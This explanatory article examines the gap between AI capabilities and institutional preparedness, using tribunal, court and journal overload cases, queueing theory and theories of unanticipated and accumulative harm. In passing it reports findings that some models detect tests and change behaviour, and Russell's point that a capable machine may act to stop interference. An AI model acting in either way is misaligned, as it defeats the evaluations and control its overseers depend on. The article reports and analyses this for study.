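# The gap between AI capabilities and institutional preparedness: whether it is a separate risk, and how to measure it

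## What the preparedness gap is

The preparedness gap is how far the demands of artificial intelligence (AI) on institutions exceed what those institutions can handle in time. Institutions here are the organisations and settled sets of rules that a society relies on, such as courts, regulators, school systems and labour markets. Much discussion of AI risk concerns systems that malfunction or that people misuse, but the preparedness gap also covers systems that work roughly as their makers intended and still cause harm because institutions were not ready for the effects.

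### An example: Australia's Fair Work Commission

The Fair Work Commission is Australia's national workplace tribunal. Employees who believe their employer dismissed them unfairly have 21 days to apply to it, and many do so without a lawyer. According to Mondaq's *Rise Of AI “Slop” Fair Work Claims*, the commission received around 30,000 matters a year before 2023 and projected 50,000 to 55,000 for the financial year 2025–26. The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims ‘placing strain’* reports 44,039 by the end of April 2026, nearly as many as the record 44,075 in the whole of the previous year.

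Justice Adam Hatcher, the commission's president, thinks chatbots are the main cause. In 2025 he gave ChatGPT a few facts about an imaginary dismissal, and in less than ten minutes he had a witness statement and an application ready to file. According to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, he told the Victorian Bar Association in February 2026 that growing use of AI by litigants was "the only reasonable inference" from the figures. He also called it a win for access to justice that a dismissed worker can now learn within minutes what remedy exists and how to apply.

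The Fair Work Commission has started to miss its target for issuing decisions within 12 weeks. Weak claims now arrive well written, so its members need longer to recognise them. AI-drafted appeal notices list many grounds, and someone has to address each one. The commission must also cut its budget by about 11 per cent, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026). In a statement of 29 May 2026, the commission called the situation "unsustainable" (Fair Work Commission, 2026).

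In this example, ChatGPT worked only partly as designed, because it invented parts of Hatcher's dismissal story. Its makers intended it to help laypeople write documents, and truthful drafts would also increase the number of filings, but some of the extra work comes from the inventions. The claim that AI caused the growth in filings is also an inference. The government has widened the commission's jurisdiction since 2022, which could explain some of the growth. HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* reports Hatcher's reply that the increase came in the traditional types of claim. This weakens the jurisdiction explanation but doesn't measure how much of the growth is due to AI. The commission has begun a research project on how litigants use AI.

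### Terms

A *capability* is a task that an AI system can perform, whether or not anyone uses it for that task yet. For example, drafting a dismissal claim from a few typed facts became a capability as soon as a chatbot could do it, before any worker had filed a claim drafted that way.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from its first demonstration to wide use. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that generative AI reached 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The spread is uneven, with the United States at 28.3 per cent. A tribunal's workload depends more on diffusion than on capability, because a drafting tool adds claims only when people use it.

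*Preparedness* is an institution's ability to prevent, absorb or repair the harm that a development would cause. For example, a tribunal might screen out hopeless claims at filing, or keep enough members in reserve to hear a surge of claims. Preparedness is specific to a development, so a tribunal that copes well with the extra claims a recession brings may still be unready for claims that run to hundreds of pages.

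*Adaptation* means changes in society that reduce the harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) uses the term in a similar way. For example, the Fair Work Commission's new guidance requires parties who use generative AI to prepare documents to disclose it and verify what it produced (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, *Mopping up AI Slop*, 2026). The guidance leaves ChatGPT as capable and as widely available as before. If OpenAI made ChatGPT refuse to draft legal claims, that would restrict the capability and would not count as adaptation.

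*Resilience* is the ability of a social system to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The commission would show resilience if the share of decisions it makes within 12 weeks returned to its old level after the surge. Resilience also covers unforeseen shocks, so an institution can prepare well for one named threat and still not be very resilient.

### Older versions of the idea

William Ogburn, an American sociologist, introduced the term *cultural lag* in *Social Change* (1922). He distinguished material culture, such as machines and buildings, from the laws and customs through which people adjust to it, and argued that material culture usually changes first. For example, machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but states began to pass effective workers' compensation laws only around 1910. In a later essay, *Cultural Lag as Theory* (1957), Ogburn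 wrote that anyone claiming a lag must identify two variables, show that they once fitted together, give dates showing that one changed sooner or more than the other, and show that they now fit less well. Most claims that AI has outpaced institutions would fail this test because they don't include dates. The test also leaves room for dispute because people disagree about what counts as a good fit, and a factory owner in 1890 may have seen nothing wrong with the existing law.

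David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is the *Collingridge dilemma*, or dilemma of control. Institutions may therefore need to do more than move faster, because an early rule may rest on a wrong guess. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. The Fair Work Commission could have written a disclosure rule for AI in 2022, before the surge, but it had no evidence that it needed one.

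Scholars of law and technology use the term *pacing problem* for the difference in speed between technical and legal change. The term is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a collection edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Marchant saw two parts to the problem: legislators write laws as if technology stood still, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust. The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has objected that talk of law "falling behind" is too general. Her *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) distinguishes four cases: a new rule is needed, it is unclear how an old rule applies, a rule covers too much or too little, or the reason for a rule has gone.

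Her distinctions help with the Australian example, where rules exist but an assumption behind them has weakened. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *AI-assisted Fair Work Commission Claims* (2026) lists the features that expose the commission: it does not apply the rules of evidence as a court would, it rarely orders the losing side to pay costs, and parties are not entitled to a lawyer. These features keep the commission open to ordinary workers. They caused less trouble when writing a claim took effort or a solicitor's fee, which kept some weak claims out.

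### Stating the gap in volume and in time

The gap can take two forms, and both are working definitions with no agreed standard behind them. In volume it is a difference over some period:

volume gap = demand − capacity

The midpoint of the Fair Work Commission's projected demand for 2025–26 is 52,500 matters, but its capacity is harder to estimate. If the commission can handle 44,000 matters a year to its usual standard, about the number it received in 2024–25, the gap is 8,500. If its 11 per cent budget cut reduces capacity in proportion, capacity falls to about 39,200 and the gap grows to about 13,300, even with no change in AI. If capacity is closer to the 30,000 matters of earlier years, the gap is about 22,500. These figures are illustrative, and they differ only because they assume different capacities. Counting matters may also understate demand, since a long AI-drafted claim takes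 more hours to read than a short one.

When an institution's capacity is unknown, the growth of its backlog can be used to estimate the volume gap. Over a year, a backlog grows by the number of new cases minus the number closed. IBTimes UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise* reports that British employment tribunals had 64,000 open single claims at the end of March 2026, up from 45,000 a year earlier. New claims therefore exceeded closed ones by 19,000, which is the tribunals' volume gap for the year if they were working at full capacity. By the end of June the backlog had reached about 70,000, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026).

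It is uncertain how much of the British gap comes from AI. Judge Barry Clarke, president of the tribunals in England and Wales, sees "absolutely no sign" of the economic downturn that usually drives such a rise in claims, and points to the ease of filing with AI. Solicitors also point to the Employment Rights Act 2025. Judges say the evidence that AI has made claims more complex is anecdotal.

In time, the gap is:

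time gap = response time − lead time

The preparedness gap is an institution's response time minus the lead time it has. Lead time runs from the first demonstration of a capability to its wide availability, including to people who would misuse it. Response time runs from the first signs of a problem to an effective countermeasure. If the gap is positive, the institution is unprepared.

If Hatcher's speech of 18 February 2026 counts as the first sign, the Fair Work Commission's response time was at least eight months. The commission published draft guidance on 24 March and the final version on 24 August, which took effect on 20 October. Eight months is a minimum because nobody yet knows whether the disclosure rules will reduce the load. Lead time was close to zero, because OpenAI put ChatGPT on the public web on 30 November 2022, so demonstration and wide availability nearly coincided. Subtracting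 the lead time leaves a time gap of at least eight months. If OpenAI had demonstrated the tool a year before releasing it, and the commission had begun work on the day of the demonstration, the same eight months of work would have given a gap of minus four months, with rules in force four months before the first AI-drafted claim.

The subtraction has a weakness, which is that the two clocks start at different moments. Lead time starts at the demonstration, while response time starts only when somebody notices a problem, which may be years later. The period in which a capability is widely available and no working measure exists is longer than the time gap:

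period of exposure = time gap + delay between demonstration and first signs

In the Australian case the delay was about 39 months, so the exposure was about 47 months, or nearly four years. Hatcher had noticed something before his speech, so the starting date could be set earlier. That would lengthen the response time and shorten the delay by the same amount, leaving the exposure unchanged. Response time alone can therefore make an institution look fast when it was late to notice.

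An institution can also have one form of the gap without the other. A tribunal with plenty of spare members could have a positive time gap and no volume gap, because it can handle the extra claims until the new rules arrive.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) express a similar gap in the control of AI systems as the systems' capabilities minus the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to constrain them. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and treat the formula as shorthand. They add that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may still be more than sufficient. The same caution applies to preparedness. A single tribunal's demand and capacity can both be measured in claims or hours of work, but there is no common unit for adding up courts, schools and hospitals,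 so a single figure for a whole country depends on how its makers weight the parts.

### Unused capability is a different gap

Some people use the term *capability overhang* for a different gap, between what AI can do and what its users do with it. For example, the AI Index reports that 88 per cent of organisations use AI in some form, but that deployment of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, remains below 10 per cent in nearly all business functions. A company that could use an agent to process its invoices but doesn't may be missing a saving, but that is not a failure to handle a harm.

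The distinction matters because faster take-up closes the gap in use but may widen the gap in preparedness. Dismissed workers who have not yet asked a chatbot for help may file with the commission once they do. The two gaps overlap when the institution itself is slow to use AI. According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth, Hatcher amended the commission's rules in July 2026 to allow for AI tools in its own work, and such tools could raise its capacity.

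### Official statements that institutions lag

Several public and academic bodies raised the concern in 2026, based on different kinds of evidence. In February, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by over 100 experts, described a gap between the pace of the technology and "our ability to implement effective safeguards". *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) summarises findings about safety testing that support him, including that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. These findings concern safeguards on AI systems and are only indirect evidence about the preparedness of courts or schools.

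The AI Index, published in April, comes closer. Its introduction describes a gap "between what AI can do and how prepared we are to manage it". In support, it cites a rise in documented AI incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362. But that count also rises when more people use AI or report problems, and it does not measure what institutions could have handled. The school figures are more useful because they compare AI use with the institutional response in the same sector. Over 80 per cent of American high school and college students use AI for schoolwork, half of middle and high schools have a policy on it, and 6 per cent of teachers call those policies clear. These figures still do not show how much harm a clear policy would prevent.

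AI100 is a Stanford project that convenes a panel every five years to answer the same twelve questions about AI. The third panel, led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, published its report on 10 November. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the report's takeaways that governance is fragmented and that few people predicted where AI would be today. On the second point, the panel went back to the 2021 panel's predictions and asked why insiders had underestimated the progress (Stanford HAI, *AI100*, 2026). The first is a judgement about how far states agree, not how quickly they act.

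Much of the panel's other evidence concerns harm. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) highlights American losses to internet crime of nearly $21 billion in 2025, up 26 per cent in a year, with much of the rise attributed to AI. Measuring a preparedness gap would also require knowing how many of these frauds police and banks could stop or remedy. The evidence on jobs is mixed. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers, but Danish research found no effect on earnings or hours.

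The United Nations made the broadest claim, which Massoud (2026) reported on 1 July in *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in 2025 to assess existing research, issued a preliminary report the same month. Nobody can test the UN's comparison as it stands, because AI, science and regulation have no common unit of speed. It becomes testable for a specific capability and a specific rule if each has a date.

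## How AI that works as intended can cause unplanned harm

One view of AI risk holds that the greatest danger is that the technology will work, people will adopt it, and society will end up with results nobody planned. The surge of claims at Australia's Fair Work Commission is a small example. The sociologist Robert Merton explained in 1936 why deliberate action so often has unexpected effects, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch have since written about AI whose effects exceed its makers' expectations. None of them claims that this is the greatest danger from AI. Merton was not writing about AI, Russell's main worry is a different one, and Critch and Russell list unexpectedly large effects as one of six types of harm, without ranking them.

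### Merton's causes of failed foresight

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), Merton gave five reasons why people who act deliberately get results they did not expect. The most obvious is ignorance. People don't know enough to predict what will happen, sometimes because they lack the time to find out. Another is error, and Merton singled out the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again although circumstances have changed. A tribunal makes this error if it plans staffing from the number of past claims when claims have just become much easier to write.

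People may also want the immediate result so badly that they ignore other consequences, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Strong values can have the same effect, because people who feel bound to act do not ask what will follow. In an example Merton took from Max Weber, Protestants who worked hard and lived frugally as a religious duty grew rich, and the wealth then weakened their frugality. Finally, a public prediction can defeat itself. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer as wealth became concentrated, and Merton suggested that socialist preaching encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process Marx had described. Warnings about institutions can also defeat themselves, because if a court prepares in response to a warning, the warning may look false afterwards.

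Merton noted that an unforeseen effect need not be bad. Chatbots, for example, also help dismissed workers with good cases who would otherwise have given up. He also pointed out that anyone who blames an action for a consequence has to show that the action caused it, which is hard when many other things changed at the same time. Most of the evidence on AI and overloaded institutions has this problem.

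### What Russell means by success

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines success as building general-purpose AI, which could quickly learn to do well at any task people can do. Russell argues that almost all AI follows a "standard model", in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people give it. People cannot write down everything they care about, so the objective will leave something out, a problem known as misspecified objectives. A capable machine will pursue that objective anyway, and it may act to stop anyone from interfering.

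Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behaviour. That uncertainty gives the machines a reason to let people switch them off. This would not solve the Fair Work Commission's problem, because a chatbot that understood exactly what a dismissed worker wanted would still help that worker and thousands of others file claims. Russell says it is still an open question how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. A machine that gave weight to everyone waiting for a hearing might behave differently, but nobody has built one.

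Two passages of Russell's essay come closer to the idea of unplanned social harm. He writes that people should judge an AI system by the consequences of deploying it, and that the field needs a theory of "sociotechnical embedding", which would do for AI what city planning does for buildings. Without such a theory, the market decides how AI fits into society, and he expects it to do this badly, partly because some of the costs fall on outsiders. He then turns to general-purpose AI, which he says is his concern in the essay.

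Near the end, Russell supposes that researchers have solved the control problem, and describes people letting machines manage their civilisation until they slowly become too feeble to do so themselves. E. M. Forster imagined such a world in *The Machine Stops* (1909). In this scenario the machines do what people ask, and the harm comes from how much people ask of them. This is a version of the claim that AI can cause harm even when it works as intended, but Russell gives it only one paragraph. In a talk two years later, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (Russell, 2024), he again focused on control, quoting Alan Turing's prediction that machines would take over and comparing a fixed objective to King Midas's wish. His work is therefore weak support for the claim that overloaded institutions are the main danger.

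### Harm on a bigger scale than the makers expected

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms to whole societies by who made the technology and what they expected it to do. Its "bigger than expected" type covers harms from AI that its makers did not expect to have a major effect on society. The paper illustrates this type with invented stories, and the most relevant here is about a chatbot that helps people talk about stress.

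In the story, the makers test the chatbot for six months. Users report large benefits and almost never regret using it, so the makers release a free version that runs without an internet connection. More than half of people aged 20 to 30 become regular users. The chatbot often advises them to get some distance from whatever is causing their stress, and many start to consider leaving a job or a course. Normally the thought would pass, but their friends are getting the same advice and considering the same thing, so whole groups of friends quit together. Unemployment rises and education suffers. The makers' test missed this because it recruited individuals, not groups of friends.

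Advice that is reasonable for any one user can cause harm when millions receive it. A chatbot that suggests lunch in Central Park gives one person a pleasant walk, but if a million chatbots send a million people there at once, the crowd is dangerous. Critch and Russell conclude that AI systems need "scope sensitivity", meaning that a system should adjust its behavior to how many copies of it are running.

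Scope sensitivity suits the park better than the tribunal. A chatbot can suggest a different park, but a worker with 21 days to challenge a dismissal can only go to the tribunal. A chatbot that held back because many others had already asked would deny one worker help to shorten the wait for another, and no developer has an obvious right to make that choice. The classification is also hard to apply to real cases, because it depends on what the makers expected. If OpenAI expected ChatGPT to change society, the overload of a tribunal is what Critch and Russell call "worse than expected". If claimants use chatbots from many companies, it may belong to the type in which no single maker is responsible.

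### How cheap writing overloads an institution

Other institutions share the tribunal's problem. Courts, journals, magazines and employers invite anyone to write to them and pay people to read what arrives. According to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, such systems "relied on the difficulty of writing and cognition to limit volume". Few institutions adopted this limit deliberately, so most had no reason to monitor it.

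The time it takes to write a claim limits which claims people file. Suppose a claim has a 5 per cent chance of winning $10,000 and there is no filing fee. On average it is worth $500. If writing it takes 20 hours and the claimant values an hour at $30, that time is worth $600, so the claimant does not file. If a chatbot cuts the work to one hour, the time is worth only $30 and filing becomes worthwhile. The same is true of a claim with a 90 per cent chance of winning $600, which is worth $540 on average. Faster writing therefore brings in weak claims for large sums and strong claims for small ones, both of which people previously had no reason to file.

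The institution's work changes much less. Somebody still has to read each claim, and polished writing can make the reading slower, as it has at the Fair Work Commission. When the number of claims outgrows the capacity to read them, a backlog forms.

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about five times its usual number of stories and stopped accepting new ones. Many senders had apparently pasted the magazine's guidelines into a chatbot and submitted the result. The magazine later reopened, saying it had an adequate way to separate human stories from machine-written ones.

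### How a queue fails

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why an office can seem to cope until shortly before it fails. Let λ be the average number of cases that arrive each day and μ the number the office can clear. If λ is smaller than μ, the mean time a case spends in the system, including its review, is:

mean time = 1 / (μ − λ)

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently of one another, that the office reviews them one at a time, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. For an office that can clear 100 cases a day, it gives these results:

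| New cases a day | Mean time in the system | Average number of cases present |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 120 | no stable value | grows by 20 a day |

An increase from 80 to 95 cases a day is about 19 per cent, but it makes the average case take four times as long, because cases arrive in clusters and an office with little spare capacity needs a long time to recover from a busy morning. At 120 cases a day the formula no longer applies, because the office never catches up. After 50 working days it has a backlog of 1,000 cases, and a new case waits ten days.

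Recovery time also depends on spare capacity. If arrivals then fall back to 80 a day, the office clears the backlog in another 50 days, but if they fall only to 95, it needs 200. A backlog can also grow without any extra cases if each case takes longer to review. If polished writing makes each review 25 per cent longer, the office can clear only 80 cases a day instead of 100, so a backlog grows even at 95 arrivals a day.

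Real courts are more complicated, since they keep many cases open at once and spend much of the time waiting for the parties. Long delays also deter some people from filing cases, so a backlog does not grow forever. The formula is still useful because it shows that delay rises slowly at first and then very fast, so an institution that watches only its average waiting time gets little warning.

### Self-represented lawsuits in American federal courts

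The best-documented overload is in the United States, where people have a right to bring a federal lawsuit without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner federal civil cases filed since 2005. The share of self-represented cases had long been about 11 per cent, but it reached 16.8 per cent in the financial year 2025. The growth was in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where the main task is to set out a story in the right form. There was almost none in patent and securities fraud cases, which need sustained expertise.

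Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *The New Pro Se* that self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 lawsuits a quarter before ChatGPT's release and 6,423 after it. But total civil filings rose by only 2.9 per cent, because lawyers filed slightly fewer. Any overload must therefore come mainly from the extra work that self-represented cases cause. Judges have to read these complaints generously and often explain procedure to the plaintiffs. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record every motion, response and order in a case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158 per cent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before capable chatbots arrived.

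Opponents also have to respond. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, found that self-represented employment lawsuits rose by 49 per cent in 2025 (Strom, 2026, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*).

A federal court cannot respond as *Clarkesworld* did, because it has no power to stop accepting cases. Only Congress can increase the number of permanent federal judges. Some judges have made rules for their own courtrooms. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began to require everyone who appeared before him, with or without a lawyer, to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Such a rule may reduce the number of invented citations, but it does not reduce the number of lawsuits. Otherwise, courts rely on their existing power to dismiss weak complaints early. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed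 61.1 per cent of the complaints that showed signs of AI drafting and 53.6 per cent of the others.

How much of the increase AI caused is in dispute. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that growing household debt leads to lawsuits involving people who cannot afford lawyers. Federal agencies also cut back enforcement in 2025, which left more people to sue for themselves. Shah and Levy used detection software, and the study they cite for its accuracy did not test it on legal documents.

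The timing gives some support to AI as an explanation. Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 3 points a year afterwards, with no sudden jump at the release. Gradual adoption of a new tool would produce this pattern, and the change remained after Cohen-Sasson adjusted for district, type of case and the pandemic. The cuts in enforcement came too late to explain the faster growth in 2024. The study did not adjust for household debt, which could still explain part of the growth.

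It would be a mistake to attribute every extra lawsuit to AI, because direct evidence of AI drafting covers only part of the increase. Self-represented lawsuits rose from an average of 4,152 to 6,423, so the increase makes up a little over a third of the recent total. In the two categories where Cohen-Sasson examined the text, about 14 per cent of complaints written without a court form showed signs of AI beyond the earlier baseline. The comparison is imprecise, though, because the two figures describe different sets of cases, and people may use a chatbot in ways that leave no trace, such as asking whether they have a case.

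It is also unclear whether the extra lawsuits are worse than earlier ones. Georgetown Law notes that in Shah and Levy's data, self-represented litigants lose somewhat less often than before ChatGPT and settle somewhat more often. Levy told MLex in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it is still "very, very, very rare" for them to win. If more of the new claims deserve a hearing than judges expected, early dismissal is the wrong remedy and the courts need more capacity.

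### Submissions to an academic journal

Academic journals are easier to study, because editors can see every manuscript, including those they reject. *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, gave its records to a task force of editors. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that the journal received 42 per cent more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. ChatGPT was already available for a year of the earlier period, so the comparison may understate AI's effect. By February 2026, most submissions contained some AI-written text, according to detection software that had flagged almost nothing in manuscripts from before ChatGPT.

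The queue calculation suggests that such an increase would take a journal from using 70 per cent of its reviewing capacity to using 99 per cent, and would push one that had been using 75 per cent over its limit.

Editors at *Organization Science* protected reviewers by rejecting more of the weak papers before review. They turned away 44 per cent of manuscripts with little or no AI writing at this stage, and 70 per cent of those that were mostly AI-written. Of the 473 mostly AI-written manuscripts, 144 went to reviewers and 15 received an invitation to revise. A quick early check like this works as long as the people doing it can keep up, and the task force warned that "the humans are getting tired". Reviewers had also begun to use AI. Their AI-written reports were harder to read and covered a narrower range of topics, so part of the extra capacity lowered the quality of reviewing.

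When Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection disappeared, so the figures do not show that AI makes a given author's work worse. AI seems to have changed who submits and how often. Rewards matter too, since the increase in AI-written submissions was larger at business schools that had responded strongly to a 2005 ranking based on publication counts. In terms of the earlier calculation, AI reduced the effort of submitting while universities kept the reward high.

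A journal therefore cannot solve the problem alone. Gartenberg and colleagues reject bans as unrealistic and say that disclosure rules do not reduce the number of submissions, an objection that also applies to the Fair Work Commission's new guidance. In WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026), the journal's editor-in-chief says that editors should start from scratch and design a new system for evaluating research. Editors in other fields report similar pressure, though with weaker evidence. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026), editors in applied linguistics and writing studies say that submissions have doubled or tripled in a year, but those figures are recollections from conferences.

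### What experts expected

Whether these outcomes were unanticipated depends partly on what informed people expected of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in the summer and autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Its participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute compared their forecasts with what happened.

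Both groups underestimated AI. In three questions, they forecast how well the best systems would score on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading by mid-2025. In a fourth, they forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a gold medal by 2025 a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and specialists 24.6 per cent. The same general progress drove all four results, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent errors would be. Participants also overestimated progress in some climate technologies, so their errors did not all come from caution about technology.

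An institution that had planned around these forecasts would have expected more time than it got. But the forecasts were about what AI can do, such as solving Olympiad problems, and a chatbot can draft a legal complaint without that ability. They are therefore weak evidence of whether anyone foresaw crowded courts and journals.

There were early and specific warnings about the social effect. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a publicly available language model to write 1,001 comments for a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments received. In a test, people did no better than guessing when they tried to tell them from human comments. Weiss informed the agency, withdrew the comments and published the result as *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites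 Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*. Anyone who accepted written submissions from the public could therefore have known, three years before ChatGPT, that a machine could produce them in bulk.

### Unforeseen harm and neglected warnings

Institutions can't plan for a specific harm that nobody could have foreseen, but they can keep spare capacity, make rules that are easy to reverse, and take regular measurements that reveal changes early. For example, a court that tracked the hours its staff spent on each new case would notice if filings became harder to read, even if it hadn't anticipated the effect of chatbots. Spare capacity is expensive, though, and looks like waste in a quiet year.

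When people foresaw a harm but did not provide for it, more research would add little. Somebody needs the duty, the money and the legal power to act on the warning. A federal judge who had read Weiss's study in 2019, for example, would have had no power to appoint another judge. In Merton's terms, the cause of such a harm is closer to immediate interest or settled values than to ignorance. Universities that reward publication counts encourage researchers to produce more papers, and a tribunal that values open access will hesitate to restore a barrier even when it sees the harm done without one.

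Most of the documented cases were partly foreseeable. Weiss showed what kind of problem to expect, but nobody predicted that the self-represented share of federal lawsuits would pass 16 per cent in 2025. An institution that knows the kind of problem but not its size can prepare in stages, for example by agreeing in advance to bring in temporary staff if filings rise by 20 per cent. It is also easier to judge whether a warning was good enough to act on if it was written down before the event, because after an overload many people will say they saw it coming.

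Shah and Levy wrote in March 2026 that they expected the effect to be larger in state courts, which handle over 90 per cent of American civil litigation and have simpler rules, lower fees and more self-represented parties than the federal courts. Their prediction can be checked against what happens in those courts.

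## How small effects add up

Slow tribunals and crowded journals do limited harm, and a country can live with many such problems. *Accumulative risk* is the risk that many small harms interact and weaken society until a modest shock does great damage. If the risk is real, anyone who judges each harm separately will underestimate the danger. The case for accumulative risk is still mostly theoretical. Researchers have measured a few of the small harms, but nobody has observed AI weakening a whole society in this way.

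### Kasirzadeh's two types of existential risk

An existential risk is a possible outcome that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two ways AI could lead to such an outcome. Under her *decisive* hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent machine. The standard example is a machine that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do it.

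Under Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and make society less resilient, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

Her causal chain begins with a local disturbance, such as a trading error or a fault in one AI model. The disturbance spreads along existing connections, as when other automated systems react to the trade. It may grow because systems that build on a wrong output add more errors. Meanwhile, disturbances from other AI systems spread through other parts of society and meet the first one. Each round leaves society less able to correct problems. Past some threshold, a disturbance that society would once have absorbed makes one system fail, and that failure brings down others that depend on it.

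Kasirzadeh illustrates the chain with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching.

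Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. People who no longer trust official information do not cooperate with the recovery. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail as conditions change. Governments are too busy with domestic problems to coordinate with each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

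The scenario shows how one harm can worsen another, but it is a poor example of a modest trigger, because a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A better test of the hypothesis would be to take a shock that countries survive today, such as a blackout in one region, and explain why it would be fatal in 2040.

### Sums, interactions and thresholds

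Small harms can add up in different ways, and each way needs different evidence. One way is simple addition. If a thousand people each lose $1,000 to a voice-cloning scam, the total loss is $1 million, and the thousandth fraud does as much damage as the first.

Harms interact when one changes the size of another. People who have seen many fake videos may ignore a genuine warning from their bank and so lose more money in a later cyberattack. Interactions can also reduce harm, since people who distrust videos are harder to fool with a fake one. Measuring interactions takes much more work than adding up separate harms, because ten harms form 45 pairs and twenty form 190.

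With a threshold, steady pressure has little visible effect until it passes a limit, as in the overloaded office described earlier. Thresholds are the hardest to study in advance because records from the years below the limit may contain little sign of where it is.

Small effects can therefore produce a large total just by adding up, so a large total would not by itself support Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, which also requires interactions and a threshold.

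### The tyranny of small decisions

In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), the American economist Alfred Kahn described how small choices can produce a large result that nobody chose. His example was the end of passenger trains to Ithaca, New York, where he taught. The railway was the only way in and out of town that worked in all weather. On most days travellers had good reasons to drive, fly or take a bus, so the trains lost money and the railway stopped running them. Residents might have paid to keep a train for bad days, but nobody offered them that choice, and they decided only how to make each journey.

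The ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to the environment in 1982. He pointed out that hundreds of separate decisions to fill in a small piece of marsh had destroyed almost half of the marshland on the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts, though nobody had planned to destroy that much.

Environmental law addresses this problem through *cumulative effects assessment*. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, American federal agencies must study the effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, told agencies to consider each project's effects together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects, whoever carried them out. An agency reviewing a dam, for example, picks a resource such as the river's salmon, lists the other pressures on the salmon, and asks whether adding the dam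 would bring the total to more than they can withstand.

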